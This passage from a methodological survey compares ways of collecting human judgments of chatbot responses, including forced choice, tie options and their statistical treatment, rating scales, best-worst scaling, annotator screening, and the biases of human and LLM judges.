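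Studies differ on whether to show annotators a reference answer. The *Selective Context* audit showed annotators the correct answer beside the two responses. *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, showed them only the instruction and the responses, although human-written answers were available. A reference helps annotators catch errors, but on open-ended requests it may also lead them to favor a response because it resembles the reference.

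Software then assigns each response to a side. Cohere randomized the order for each comparison. Balancing the sides exactly is safer in a small study, because with 60 pairs, coin tosses will produce a split of 38 to 22 or worse about one time in twenty. The evaluator should also store the order of each pair, which is needed to check later whether annotators favoured one side.

Showing more than two responses at once gives annotators more to read. Sencar and colleagues' tool for collecting training data displayed answers from three models side by side. The team considered showing more, but the long answers made the comparison too tiring for the experts.

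### Wording the question

The meaning of a label depends on the instructions annotators receive, but few evaluators publish theirs in full. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, does. Its annotators chose "response 1", "response 2" or "both are equal", then recorded a 20- to 35-second spoken explanation of why they had picked one response and rejected the other. They could choose "both are equal" only if necessary, when they were unable to analyse the responses or when both were "garbage". If both responses were good, they had to pick the better one. If one was only 30–40% relevant and the other was garbage, they could pick the partly relevant one.

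In this dataset, "Both are equal" therefore mostly means that both responses were useless or that the annotator couldn't judge them, and rarely that they were equally good. A response can also win even if two-thirds of it is irrelevant. Someone who reused the labels without reading the instructions would probably misunderstand both the ties and the wins.

The spoken explanation makes careless clicking take more effort and gives the researchers some evidence of the criteria people used. This evidence is not conclusive, because people can invent a good reason for a choice they have already made.

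Instructions also differ in how much weight they give to correctness. In the *Selective Context* audit, correctness came first, and length, fluency, politeness and formatting counted only when the responses were otherwise equal. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a fictional user and judged which answer to a coding question suited that person better. They were explicitly told that correctness was not the criterion. A friendly, well-organised answer with a bug should lose under the first set of instructions but could win under the second. Both are defensible, since the second study was about personal fit. If annotators are asked only "Which response is better?", each has to decide how much correctness counts, and their decisions will differ.

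An evaluator who wants to know why people prefer a response can ask about named criteria as well as the overall preference, but must then decide which to ask first. Anand and colleagues had listeners choose overall between "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" and "Both Bad". The software then locked that answer and only afterwards revealed six more questions about the same recordings, on:

- intelligibility
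- expressiveness
- voice quality
- liveliness
- hallucinations, such as skipped words
- background noise

The lock records the listener's immediate reaction before a list of criteria can influence it. *From Feelings to Metrics* instead put seven criteria, including clarity, tone and mental effort, before the overall choice. Cohere's annotators also scored each response separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and could mark common types of failure, before comparing the two.

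Asking about details first probably makes people read more carefully, but it also draws their attention to things they might have ignored. Someone who has just answered a question about background noise is more likely to let a faint hiss decide the overall choice. The overall question should therefore come first if the aim is to predict what users will like, and the criteria first if the aim is to apply a fixed standard. None of these three studies tried both orders, so it isn't clear how much the order matters.

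Locking the overall choice stops the detailed answers from influencing it, but the choice can still influence the detailed answers. A listener who has chosen A may then favour A on all six criteria to be consistent. Anand and colleagues trained a program to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers, and it was right 86% of the time in languages it had not been trained on. They take this as a sign that listeners apply stable criteria, but some of that accuracy could come from listeners adjusting their detailed answers to match a choice they could no longer change. Asking a second group of listeners for the detailed answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

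### Recruiting and checking annotators

Anand and colleagues screened their listeners in two stages. Candidates first heard a clean recording and a clearly degraded one and had to say which was better. Those who passed made further choices and justified them using the study's criteria. Candidates who passed both stages were then trained on the guidelines and the software. More than 1,900 native speakers supplied over 120,000 comparisons.

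*HREF* screened annotators with ten pairs that each had an obvious winner and required at least nine correct answers. Fifty people took the test, and 16 joined the study. Someone who guesses on every pair passes about 1% of the time, so the test excludes nearly all random clickers. But someone who gets only 80% of easy pairs right still passes 38% of the time, and the test shows little about how anyone will judge difficult pairs. The answers also have to be obvious to everyone. If they depend on the researchers' taste, the test will select people who share it, which inflates their later agreement.

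Screening annotators by work history is cheaper. For one of its experiments, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) recruited workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk who had completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted, across all kinds of tasks, so it is better evidence of diligence than of skill at judging text.

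Screening can't detect people who lose interest later, so evaluators often hide attention checks among the ordinary pairs, such as a pair in which one response answers a different prompt. Someone who clicks at random throughout has a 3% chance of passing five such checks, compared with 24% for someone who reads properly half the time and clicks at random otherwise. A few checks are enough to find the worst annotators but not the occasionally careless ones.

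Repeated items let the evaluator measure how reliable the labels are. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, each annotator judged ten regular items, plus two calibration items given to every annotator. Two shared items might be enough to spot someone who has misread the instructions, but they are far too few to estimate an agreement rate.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, whose advice on fitting scores comes mostly from work on image quality, recommend that each person make every comparison at least three times, because unusual annotators are otherwise hard to identify. Such repetition is more practical for images than for text. *HREF*'s annotators spent about three minutes on each pair, so judging 100 pairs three times would take each person about fifteen hours. Many annotators would also remember their earlier answers.

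To find unusual annotators, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk leave out each person's data in turn, fit the scores to the rest, and calculate how probable that person's choices are under those scores. In a video-processing dataset, one of 18 viewers stood out clearly. This viewer disagreed with the others about three methods but otherwise followed the same pattern, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk kept the data. They advise against excluding annotators automatically. This advice seems even more important for chatbot responses, where an unusual annotator may just have different taste.

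The evaluator must also decide how many people judge each pair. *HREF* used four and *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases* used groups of three. Cohere spread each run of 800 comparisons over about 65 annotators, or roughly 12 comparisons each if every pair received one label. An odd number of judges prevents an even split when there are only two options, but not when there are more. Sencar and colleagues gave three judges four options, and for their two most similar models the judges reached no majority on a quarter of the prompts. The researchers left those prompts out of the significance test.

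### Whether to force a choice

The most disputed decision is whether to offer a tie option. Annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, could declare a tie but were told to do so "sparingly", only if they really couldn't decide. The instructions for the *Selective Context* audit explicitly allowed a tie whenever the responses were equivalent. Tie rates vary widely between studies, from 4.9% in *HREF* to between 14% and 18% in the human data used by *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which contain almost 14,000 comparisons of arguments. Sencar and colleagues' judges declared ties in 36% of cases when comparing the two most similar models in the study. The tasks differ too much to tell how far the wording of the instructions explains this variation.

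The case for forcing a choice is that people who feel they are guessing often do better than chance. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, make the case against it. Their model starts, like Thurstone's, with a noisy impression of each item. The judge considers the difference D, the impression of the second item minus that of the first, and compares it with two cut-offs, δ₁ and δ₂:

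- if D is below δ₁, the judge picks the first item
- if D is above δ₂, the judge picks the second
- if D lies in between, the judge is undecided

With a tie option, undecided judges can report a tie. Without one, they have to guess, and they may not guess evenly. If they pick the first item with probability κ when undecided, then

P(first chosen) = P(D < δ₁) + κ × P(δ₁ < D < δ₂).

Suppose two responses are equally good, each impression has a standard deviation of 1, and annotators are undecided when their impressions of the two differ by less than 0.5. Annotators then prefer each response 36% of the time and are undecided 28% of the time. A three-option task would record these percentages. If the task forces a choice and undecided annotators pick the first response 80% of the time, the first response wins 58% of the comparisons, even though annotators prefer the two equally often.

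Randomising the order fixes most of this problem. Suppose response A is better by a d′ of 1, which gives a 76% win rate without any guessing. With the same cut-offs and the same biased guessing, A wins 81% of the time when it comes first and 68% when it comes second. The average is 75%, the same as with unbiased guessing. The overall win rate is therefore nearly right, but many individual labels still depend on the order.

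Randomising which side each response appears on doesn't help if the guesses follow a feature of the responses themselves. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A always writes more. If annotators are undecided in just over a quarter of comparisons and pick the longer response in 80% of those, A wins 58% of all comparisons. About 380 judgments would usually be enough to find a statistically significant difference between them. A tie option would show how many of the choices were guesses.

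Forced-choice data can't show whether anyone was guessing. The 58% preference for the first of two equal responses could also come from annotators who are never undecided but pick the second response only if it seems better by at least 0.3 on the d′ scale. When A is better by a d′ of 1, these annotators choose it 82% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second, compared with 81% and 68% for the biased guessers. Telling the two groups apart would take a very large experiment.

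García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show how this can undermine a conclusion, using data from two people who compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines. A line's orientation is known to affect how long it looks. Yet when the two people had only two options, a model that included indecision and biased guessing but no effect of orientation fitted their answers almost as well as a model with that effect. When they could also report indecision, the model without the effect fitted very badly.

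They also simulated 2,000 sets of data and found that the three-option format gave more accurate estimates of the true values. This evidence is limited because the simulated judges behaved as the indecision model requires, and their cut-offs were so far apart that they were undecided on at least 84% of trials with two equal items. Annotators of AI responses declare ties much less often, so a tie option probably improves the estimates less in their case.

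Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) provide evidence against the model in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*. Their participants saw a striped patch and reported which way it was tilted. To separate a bias in seeing from a bias in answering, the researchers varied whether people judged the tilt relative to an imagined point on the left or on the right, which reversed the answer for each tilt. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in how they saw the patch and 15 had a bias towards a particular answer.

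The researchers then fitted both models to the 19 data sets with a significant answering bias. In plain signal detection theory, a biased person has a single shifted cut-off and never guesses. This model scored better than the indecision model in 18 of the 19 sets, on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It scored better than a simplified indecision model with symmetrical cut-offs in all 19.

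This counts against the claim that people guess whenever a difference is small, but it isn't strong evidence that they never do. The participants judged one patch at a time, not two, and could not report indecision. As the example with 81% and 82% shows, the two models can predict almost the same forced choices. The model with fewer parameters then scores better on the measure, and in both comparisons that model is plain signal detection theory.

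Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against a tie option for a different reason. In their simulations, a "no preference" button made the estimated scores more stable but too close together, and the resulting error outweighed the gain in stability. The error arose because their analysis treated each tie as half a vote for each item, so a small real difference often counted as none. They accept that a model of ties could remove the error, but their software did not support such models, and fitting one well would require extra data, such as how often people press the button for two identical items.

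The two recommendations are therefore compatible. A tie option adds information if the evaluator models the ties, but can do harm if the evaluator treats them carelessly. An evaluator can also collect both kinds of data by offering a tie option and then asking anyone who uses it which response they would pick if they had to. If those second answers favour one system much more often than chance would explain, the ties hid a real preference. *PRE* (2024), which tested language models as judges, did something similar by collecting a direct comparison when two summaries received the same rating on a five-point scale.

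### Counting the ties

When annotators declare ties, the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Suppose A wins 450 of 1,000 comparisons, B wins 350 and 200 are ties.

The simplest rule is to drop the ties, which leaves A with 450 wins out of 800, or 56.3%. Another is to give each system half a vote per tie, which gives A 550 votes out of 1,000, or 55%. Cohere uses this rule, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana trace back to Fechner. An evaluator who wants to be sure that a new system is better might count every tie against it, which gives A 45%.

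Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 works like the indecision model with symmetrical cut-offs, except that it uses Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. A wins only if it seems better by more than a certain amount. If v_A and v_B are the positive scores from Luce's rule, then

P(A wins) = v_A / (v_A + θv_B) and P(B wins) = v_B / (v_B + θv_A),

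and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger value means more ties. With θ = 1 there are none, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the example, θ is about 1.51 and v_A/v_B is about 1.23. If annotators had no tie option and followed the slightest lean, A would win 55.2% of the time.

Davidson's model of 1970 treats a tie as a third option in Luce's rule, with a score of its own:

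P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B)).

The probabilities of a win for A and a win for B have the same denominator as the probability of a tie, with v_A and v_B as their numerators. The square root makes ties most common when the scores are equal, and ν sets how common they are. Because ties reduce both systems' win probabilities by the same proportion, the odds between A and B stay at 450 to 350, and A's win rate without ties is again 56.3%. For a single pair, Davidson's model therefore gives the same result as dropping the ties. With many systems the results can differ, because frequent ties also count as evidence that two scores are close.

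| Rule | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 56.3% | 44 |
| Davidson | 56.3% | 44 |
| Rao-Kupper | 55.2% | 36 |
| Half vote | 55.0% | 35 |
| Ties count against A | 45.0% | −35 |

The choice between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models depends on how undecided annotators would vote if they had to pick a winner. Davidson's model assumes they would split in the same proportion as everyone else, while the Rao-Kupper model assumes they would split more evenly, which seems more plausible.

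The gap between the rules grows with the share of ties. Counting each tie as half a vote multiplies the preference margin among decisive judgments by the share of judgments that are decisive. Here 80% are decisive, so the margin falls from 0.0625 to 0.05. In an extreme case, if A won nine comparisons, lost one and tied 990, its win rate would be 90% with ties dropped and 50.4% with half votes. The first figure shows which system is better when people notice a difference, and the second shows how rarely they do. A reader needs both figures, or the counts of wins, losses and ties.

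Sencar and colleagues report all the outcomes separately, so readers can apply another rule. The version with extra training won 51.3% of their judgments and lost 14.4%, and the rest were ties or joint failures. Its win rate would be 68% under the half-vote rule and 78% with the undecided judgments dropped. Win rates of 51% in one study and 78% in another could therefore describe the same result.

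Ties are most common between closely matched models, where they matter most. Among the Arena pairs that Lee examined, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. Both tie models predict more ties in close pairs, but the difference they predict is smaller than the one observed. When fitted to a typical close pair, with a margin of 0.072, Rao-Kupper predicts ties in about 15% of comparisons for a pair with the median margin of 0.321, and Davidson predicts about 17%. These figures are rough because the medians do not come from the same pair, but they also favour Rao-Kupper.

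Lee also finds that counting ties as half votes shrinks the estimated margins. But half votes vary less than full wins and losses, which helps offset the smaller margins. Lee's formula treats every judgment as a full win or loss, so he overstates how much harder it is to detect differences when ties are counted. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the evaluator needs to collect about 840 judgments for 90% power whether ties count as half votes or are dropped, although dropping them leaves only about 670 judgments to analyze.

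### "Both good", "both bad" and "much better"

A plain "tie" can mean that both responses were excellent or that both were useless. A developer might release either system in the first case and neither in the second. Aya's annotators could therefore choose "Both good" or "Both bad", with a separate label for an incomprehensible prompt. The *Selective Context* audit combined "both bad" with "cannot judge", so readers can't tell whether the models did badly or the question was faulty.

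These labels record whether the responses were any good, which a forced choice does not. They don't help to rank the two systems, and Boubdir and colleagues counted both as ties. Each annotator must also decide how good is good enough, so harsh and lenient annotators will use the labels differently. Comparing two responses otherwise largely avoids this problem.

In Sencar and colleagues' study, some judges used the "Both Fail" option much more than others. The judges compared answers from the same basic model with those from two improved versions, one version at a time. Of the pairs that one judge marked "Both Fail" in the comparison with the second version, 81% were for prompts that the same judge had also marked "Both Fail" in the comparison with the first. For the other two judges, the figures were 5% and 13%. Sencar and colleagues suggest that the second version's training had made some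 answers worse. These two judges may instead have changed their standards between comparisons. Showing them some of the pairs again would help to decide between these explanations.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. Cohere offered five options: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, and B much better. *PRE* used seven levels, from −3 to 3. NVIDIA's six-point scale, by contrast, has no option for a tie.

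Accounting for the strength of preferences can change the winner. Suppose that 55 of 100 annotators find A slightly better, 35 find B much better, and 10 declare a tie. If the evaluator ignores strength and splits the ties, A wins with 60%. If "much better" counts twice as much as "slightly better", B wins by 70 points to 55. This could happen if A is a little more pleasant to read on most prompts but badly wrong on the others. The data don't determine whether "much" should count twice as much as "slightly", or five times.

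Cohere merged the strong and weak preferences when it calculated win rates. Using the full scale would not have changed the ranking of its models, but Cohere kept the five options because they helped annotators feel confident in their answers. Presumably annotators find it easier to choose "slightly better" than an unqualified win. Merging also removes some differences between annotators, since what one person calls "much better" may be only "slightly better" to another.

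Strength of preference differs from confidence, which *From Feelings to Metrics* recorded separately as low, medium or high. An annotator may be certain that one response is slightly better because it has one fewer typo. An annotator may also think that a response is much better if its statistics are correct, but have no idea whether they are.

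## Forced choice compared with rating scales

With a rating scale, annotators give each response its own score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. An annotator who reads the two explanations of why the sea is salty might give the short one a 5 and the long one a 3. These scores show that the annotator prefers the short explanation but doesn't consider either useless. Ratings contain all the information a forced choice does, and more, only if annotators use the scale consistently and their opinion of a response stays the same when they see another one beside it.

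### The case for each format

Annotators who compare responses don't have to remember what kind of answer they gave a 4 last week. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how consistent ratings are. Their crowd workers rated words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), then rated 180 of them again minutes to days later. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. This is only weak evidence for comparisons, because the researchers didn't test whether people also change their minds about those, and because most of the changes must have been a single point on a nine-point scale.

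Comparisons may also reveal small differences that a scale hides. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot. The customers gave 44% of the conversations the top score of 5, but an expert who reviewed 50 of these gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Amazon's internal studies found that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

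The main advantage of ratings is that they show whether a response is any good. In a forced choice, a poor system can beat a very poor one by a wide margin, as Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) point out in *To Rate or Not To Rate*.

Rating every answer also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many systems, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. The test set in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 3,900 answers to rate or 9,750 pairs to compare. But researchers can fit Bradley-Terry scores without having every pair judged. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons on 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each item. They had people rate 15 responses per prompt but compare only a sample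 of 10 of the 105 possible pairs, which produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 preference labels.

Annotators can judge several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, when comparing pairs as well as when rating single responses, so this is hardly an advantage of ratings, although it is often cited as one. The study of Indian-language speech systems, for example, had annotators compare pairs on six criteria.

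In theory, ratings also give more information about each response. Suppose that annotators form a noisy impression of each response, as in Thurstone's model, and can report it exactly. Two ratings then show the size of the difference between two responses, while a forced choice shows only its direction. When the difference is small, forced choice therefore needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many comparisons. Detecting the difference behind a 56% win rate would take about 731 forced choices or about 465 pairs of ratings.

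This calculation assumes that the same person rates both responses. If different people rate them, differences in harshness add to the noise. If τ is the standard deviation of harshness across annotators divided by the standard deviation of the noise in a single impression, the number of rated pairs needed is multiplied by 1 + τ², and the advantage of ratings disappears when τ exceeds about 0.75. The case for comparisons is even stronger if almost half the scores on the scale are 5. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine which format is more efficient.

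### Speed, agreement and cost

Wolfert and Kucherenko's study used videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from three models of differing quality. A hundred people judged how human-like the movements were, using both formats. They took an average of 25 seconds to compare two videos and 31 seconds to rate two. This small difference may have arisen because people could play both videos at once only when comparing them.

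Agreement was also higher for comparisons than for ratings. The average of 12 people's judgments had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. For a single person, agreement corrected for chance was low in both formats, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. The two formats produced similar but far from identical rankings of the videos (a rank correlation of about 0.45), and both showed that one pair of models differed more than the other. Participants had no clear overall preference for either format.

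Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, reach a very different conclusion about cost. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base answer one question, "Why are listening tests conducted?", from a short passage on an intranet page. They generated 20 answers per model and kept a good one and a bad one from each. Twenty people then judged the eight texts, with five people assigned to each of four formats:

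- **Pairwise comparison:** choosing the better text in all 28 possible pairs, on each of ten criteria
- **Direct rating:** scoring each text from 1 to 5 on the same ten criteria
- **Yes/no judgment:** saying whether each text met each criterion, with an "I don't know" option
- **Best-worst scaling:** picking the best and worst of four texts, on honesty or comprehensibility, in 28 sets

Popp and colleagues used the results to estimate how many participants a properly powered study would need, at a wage of €12 an hour.

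| Format | Mean time per person | People needed to compare 8 texts | Cost | People needed to compare 4 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 61 min | 187 | €2,297 | 299 | €3,673 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 min | 153 | €1,170 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no judgment | 33 min | 160 | €1,044 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Direct rating | 26 min | 13 | €69 | 32 | €169 |

By these estimates, comparing the four models costs about 22 times as much with pairwise comparison as with direct rating. The time each person took accounts for only a factor of 2.3. The pairwise group took longer mostly because the design had each participant make 280 choices, compared with 80 ratings in the rating group. Each choice took less time than a rating, about 13 seconds compared with 20.

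Many of those choices were also wasted, because three of the bad texts were nonsense. Luminous had produced only the letters A to E, one per line, and Mistral had repeated the same phrase over and over. Of the 28 pairs, 15 matched a sensible text with a nonsensical one, and three matched two nonsensical texts. Three of the five people in this group found the task tedious or exhausting, and some participants began skimming. An evaluator comparing four models would normally show one answer from each, which makes six pairs, and could leave some of those out.

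The rest of the cost difference comes from the estimated sample sizes, which are very uncertain because they are based on the judgments of five people per format. The nonsense may also have made rating unusually easy by giving everyone a clear example of a 1. The study is good evidence that judging every pair on ten criteria is slow, but poor evidence that ratings need a tenth as many participants.

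GPT-4 ranked first in all four formats, but the order of the other models varied. It was followed by Luminous, Llama and then Mistral in pairwise comparison, by Llama, Luminous and then Mistral in direct rating and yes/no judgment, and by Mistral, Llama and then Luminous in best-worst scaling. The best-worst scaling result conflicts with the paper's main text, which says that Mistral came last in every format.

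The scores for individual texts help explain these differences. Luminous's good text came first in every format except yes/no judgment, where it came a close second to Llama's. GPT-4's good text was last or second to last among the four good ones, but GPT-4 won overall because its bad text was still a sensible answer. The order of the other three models depended heavily on how much nonsense lowered a model's score in each format. Under best-worst scaling, people most often chose Luminous's five letters as the worst text, which put Luminous last. With five people per format, chance could also explain some of the differences.

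### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between pairwise comparison and a full ranking. If an annotator sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, that settles every pair except B and C, or five of the six. There are 12 possible answers, so each carries up to 3.6 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for picking the best of four and 4.6 for ranking all four. One simple score for an item is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

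Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and phrases, collecting the same number of annotations in each format, about 64,000. To measure reliability, they split each set of annotations randomly in half, scored the items separately from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

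Each best-worst annotation, however, involves reading four terms, so three annotations per term mean reading 12 terms, compared with 10 for the ratings. The method reduces the number of answers people give, but not the amount they read. That hardly matters for single words, which take almost no time to read, but reading four chatbot responses can take several minutes. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the method to whole tweets, which are still much shorter than most chatbot responses. In Popp and colleagues' study, best-worst scaling took 12 minutes longer than direct rating, even though it covered two criteria instead of ten.

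The advantage of best-worst scaling was greatest for phrases that were hard to place on a scale. For 83 mildly positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", scores from the two halves of the annotations correlated at 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Correlations tend to be lower when items are similar, but the drop was much larger for ratings. Responses from two good chatbots may also be hard to distinguish on a scale, so best-worst scaling could be useful for comparing short ones.

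### When choices and ratings disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and choices favour the same responses. They used answers from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that is very weak by current standards. One group of 13 crowd workers rated individual answers from 1 to 7, while another 13 compared 500 pairs and could call the two answers in a pair equal. They combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the higher-rated answer had also won the comparison.

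They found that the formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, though the paper's introduction swaps the two figures. This sounds as if people usually reversed their preferences, but the researchers also counted a disagreement whenever one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The human results were:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
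| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave opposite verdicts on only about one pair in seven. Ratings produced ties on 41% of pairs and comparisons on 31%, which fits the claim that comparisons reveal differences that rating scales don't capture.

Even this may overstate the effect of the format, because different people used each format. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the pairwise format, they gave half a point if only one side declared a tie. By that rule, agreement between one person and the majority of three others was 62.7%, and the table above gives 63% agreement between ratings and choices. Agreement between the formats was therefore about as high as agreement between people using the same format. A combined judgment should be steadier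 than a single person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but most of the 59.4% could be ordinary disagreement between people.

A better test would have the same people use each format twice, to measure how much their answers vary within the same format. Jiang and colleagues' data, with 25 people per item, could at least reduce the noise, but their main analysis treats the two formats separately. In that analysis, automated scorers match people less well on responses of similar quality in both formats.

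Bansal and colleagues also tested whether an evaluation favours systems trained with the same format. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Random Alpaca answers won 33.9% of these comparisons, answers picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and answers picked by the choice-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on random answers by 5 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3.

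The choice-trained system did 5.9 points better under comparisons, which is about two standard errors if the results for the two systems are independent. The ratings-trained system did 0.7 points better under ratings, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 instructions. So there is some evidence that comparisons favour systems trained on comparisons, but almost none that ratings favour systems trained on ratings.

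In Liang and colleagues' study, experts compared pairs of conversations that customers had already rated. The experts disagreed with the order implied by the ratings on about a third of pairs overall, on 45% when the ratings differed by one point, and on 16% when they differed by four. A one-point difference between two customers' ratings therefore predicted the experts' choice only slightly better than chance. The customers had taken part in the conversations and the experts had not, so again the disagreement cannot be attributed to the format alone.

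### The problem with averaging ratings

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that average ratings can misrepresent people's preferences even when every annotator answers carefully. A five-point scale only puts responses in order, but averaging assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An annotator may use 1 for harmful responses and 2 for useless ones, yet see little difference between a 4 and a 5.

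Rounding can reverse the ranking of two systems even if the steps on the rating scale are equal. Suppose an annotator privately values every response from system X at 3.4, which rounds to 3. The annotator values half of system Y's responses at 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the other half at 3.6, which rounds to 4. X is better on average, at 3.4 to 3.1, but Y gets the higher average rating, at 3.5 to 3. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, which is common when developers compare a new model with the previous one. A finer scale, such as 0 to 100, reduces the problem.

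Annotators also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one gives scores between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 100, the second has ten times as much influence on the average difference between systems. Having everyone rate every system cancels out differences in harshness, but not differences in range. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that annotators' scores can be combined if everyone agrees on what the best and worst possible responses are. An evaluator might get this agreement for a translation by supplying a correct version and a wrong one, but not for a story, because nobody can supply the best possible one.

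Their argument does not favour forced choice, however. A system that wins 60% of comparisons may still be worse if it occasionally fails catastrophically, and the win rate alone can't show this. They propose having annotators judge the systems directly, by reading several outputs from each and estimating the chance, from 0 to 100%, that system X is the better writer.

In their test, 90 people judged stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The researchers expected five results, mostly that people would prefer each larger model to the next smaller one. Answers to the new question matched all five, while ratings on a five-point scale matched two. Ratings also favoured the larger model in the other two comparisons between model sizes, but those differences were not statistically significant.

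The fifth expected result was that people would have no preference between human stories and those of the largest model. This was based on an earlier finding that people could not tell human and machine writing apart, which doesn't show that they like both equally. The ratings that favoured the machine's stories may therefore have been accurate. The experiment also didn't include forced choices between individual stories, so it can't show whether those would have worked better than ratings.

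### Why seeing responses together can reverse an order

Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people may rate one option higher when they judge each separately but prefer the other when they see both. Hsee (1998) asked people to value two dinnerware sets. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both valued the larger set more highly.

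*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes that preferences can reverse between separate and joint evaluation because some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who sees a single set of plates can easily tell whether one is broken, but not whether 31 pieces is a lot. Features that are hard to judge alone count for more when people see the options together. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies with such reversals and explain them the same way.

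The same thing could happen with chatbot responses. Suppose one answer lists eight side effects of a drug and contains a typo, while another lists five and has no typo. Someone who reads only the first will notice the typo but may not know whether the list is complete. Seeing the second answer makes it obvious that the first covers more, so the comparison here draws attention to an important difference.

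A side-by-side display can also draw attention to irrelevant differences, such as length. A 300-word answer may not seem long until it appears beside a 150-word one. If annotators take length as a sign of effort, the display will strengthen that bias. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average the values of the items in a bundle when they judge it alone, but add them when they compare it with another bundle. This effect could also reward padding. Suppose that an answer gives two tips, each worth 9 out of 10, and the model adds a third worth 3. The average falls from 9 to 7, which would lower the answer's rating, but the sum rises from 18 to 21, which would help it win a comparison.

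Comparing responses seems to strengthen the biases of some language models. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges on 319 pairs in which one response looked good but failed to follow the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose the correct response 52% of the time when it scored each one separately, but only 36% when it compared them. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the stronger model, fell only from 88% to 86%. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the weaknesses of the response it had chosen.

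On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time when it compared the two responses and 52% when it scored each separately. Part of comparison's advantage may come from the benchmark, because the human labels were also comparisons. Separate scores can also produce ties, which count as errors when the human picked a winner.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of style more directly. They took the response an LLM judge had ranked lower and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judge's comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by its scores. The scores were probably more stable partly because they were less sensitive. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. That was correct for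 those pairs, but a judge that gives most responses the same score will also miss some real differences.

Neither study tested people, and Jeong and colleagues support the parallel with people only by citing older psychological research on how people simplify complex decisions. The closest human evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who found no sign of a preference for length in either format. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers were not consistently longer. But the answers were short, and the researchers didn't rewrite any to test the effect of style. So the claim that comparisons strengthen superficial biases is well supported for some LLM judges but is only a plausible hypothesis for people judging chatbot responses.

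### What happened in machine translation

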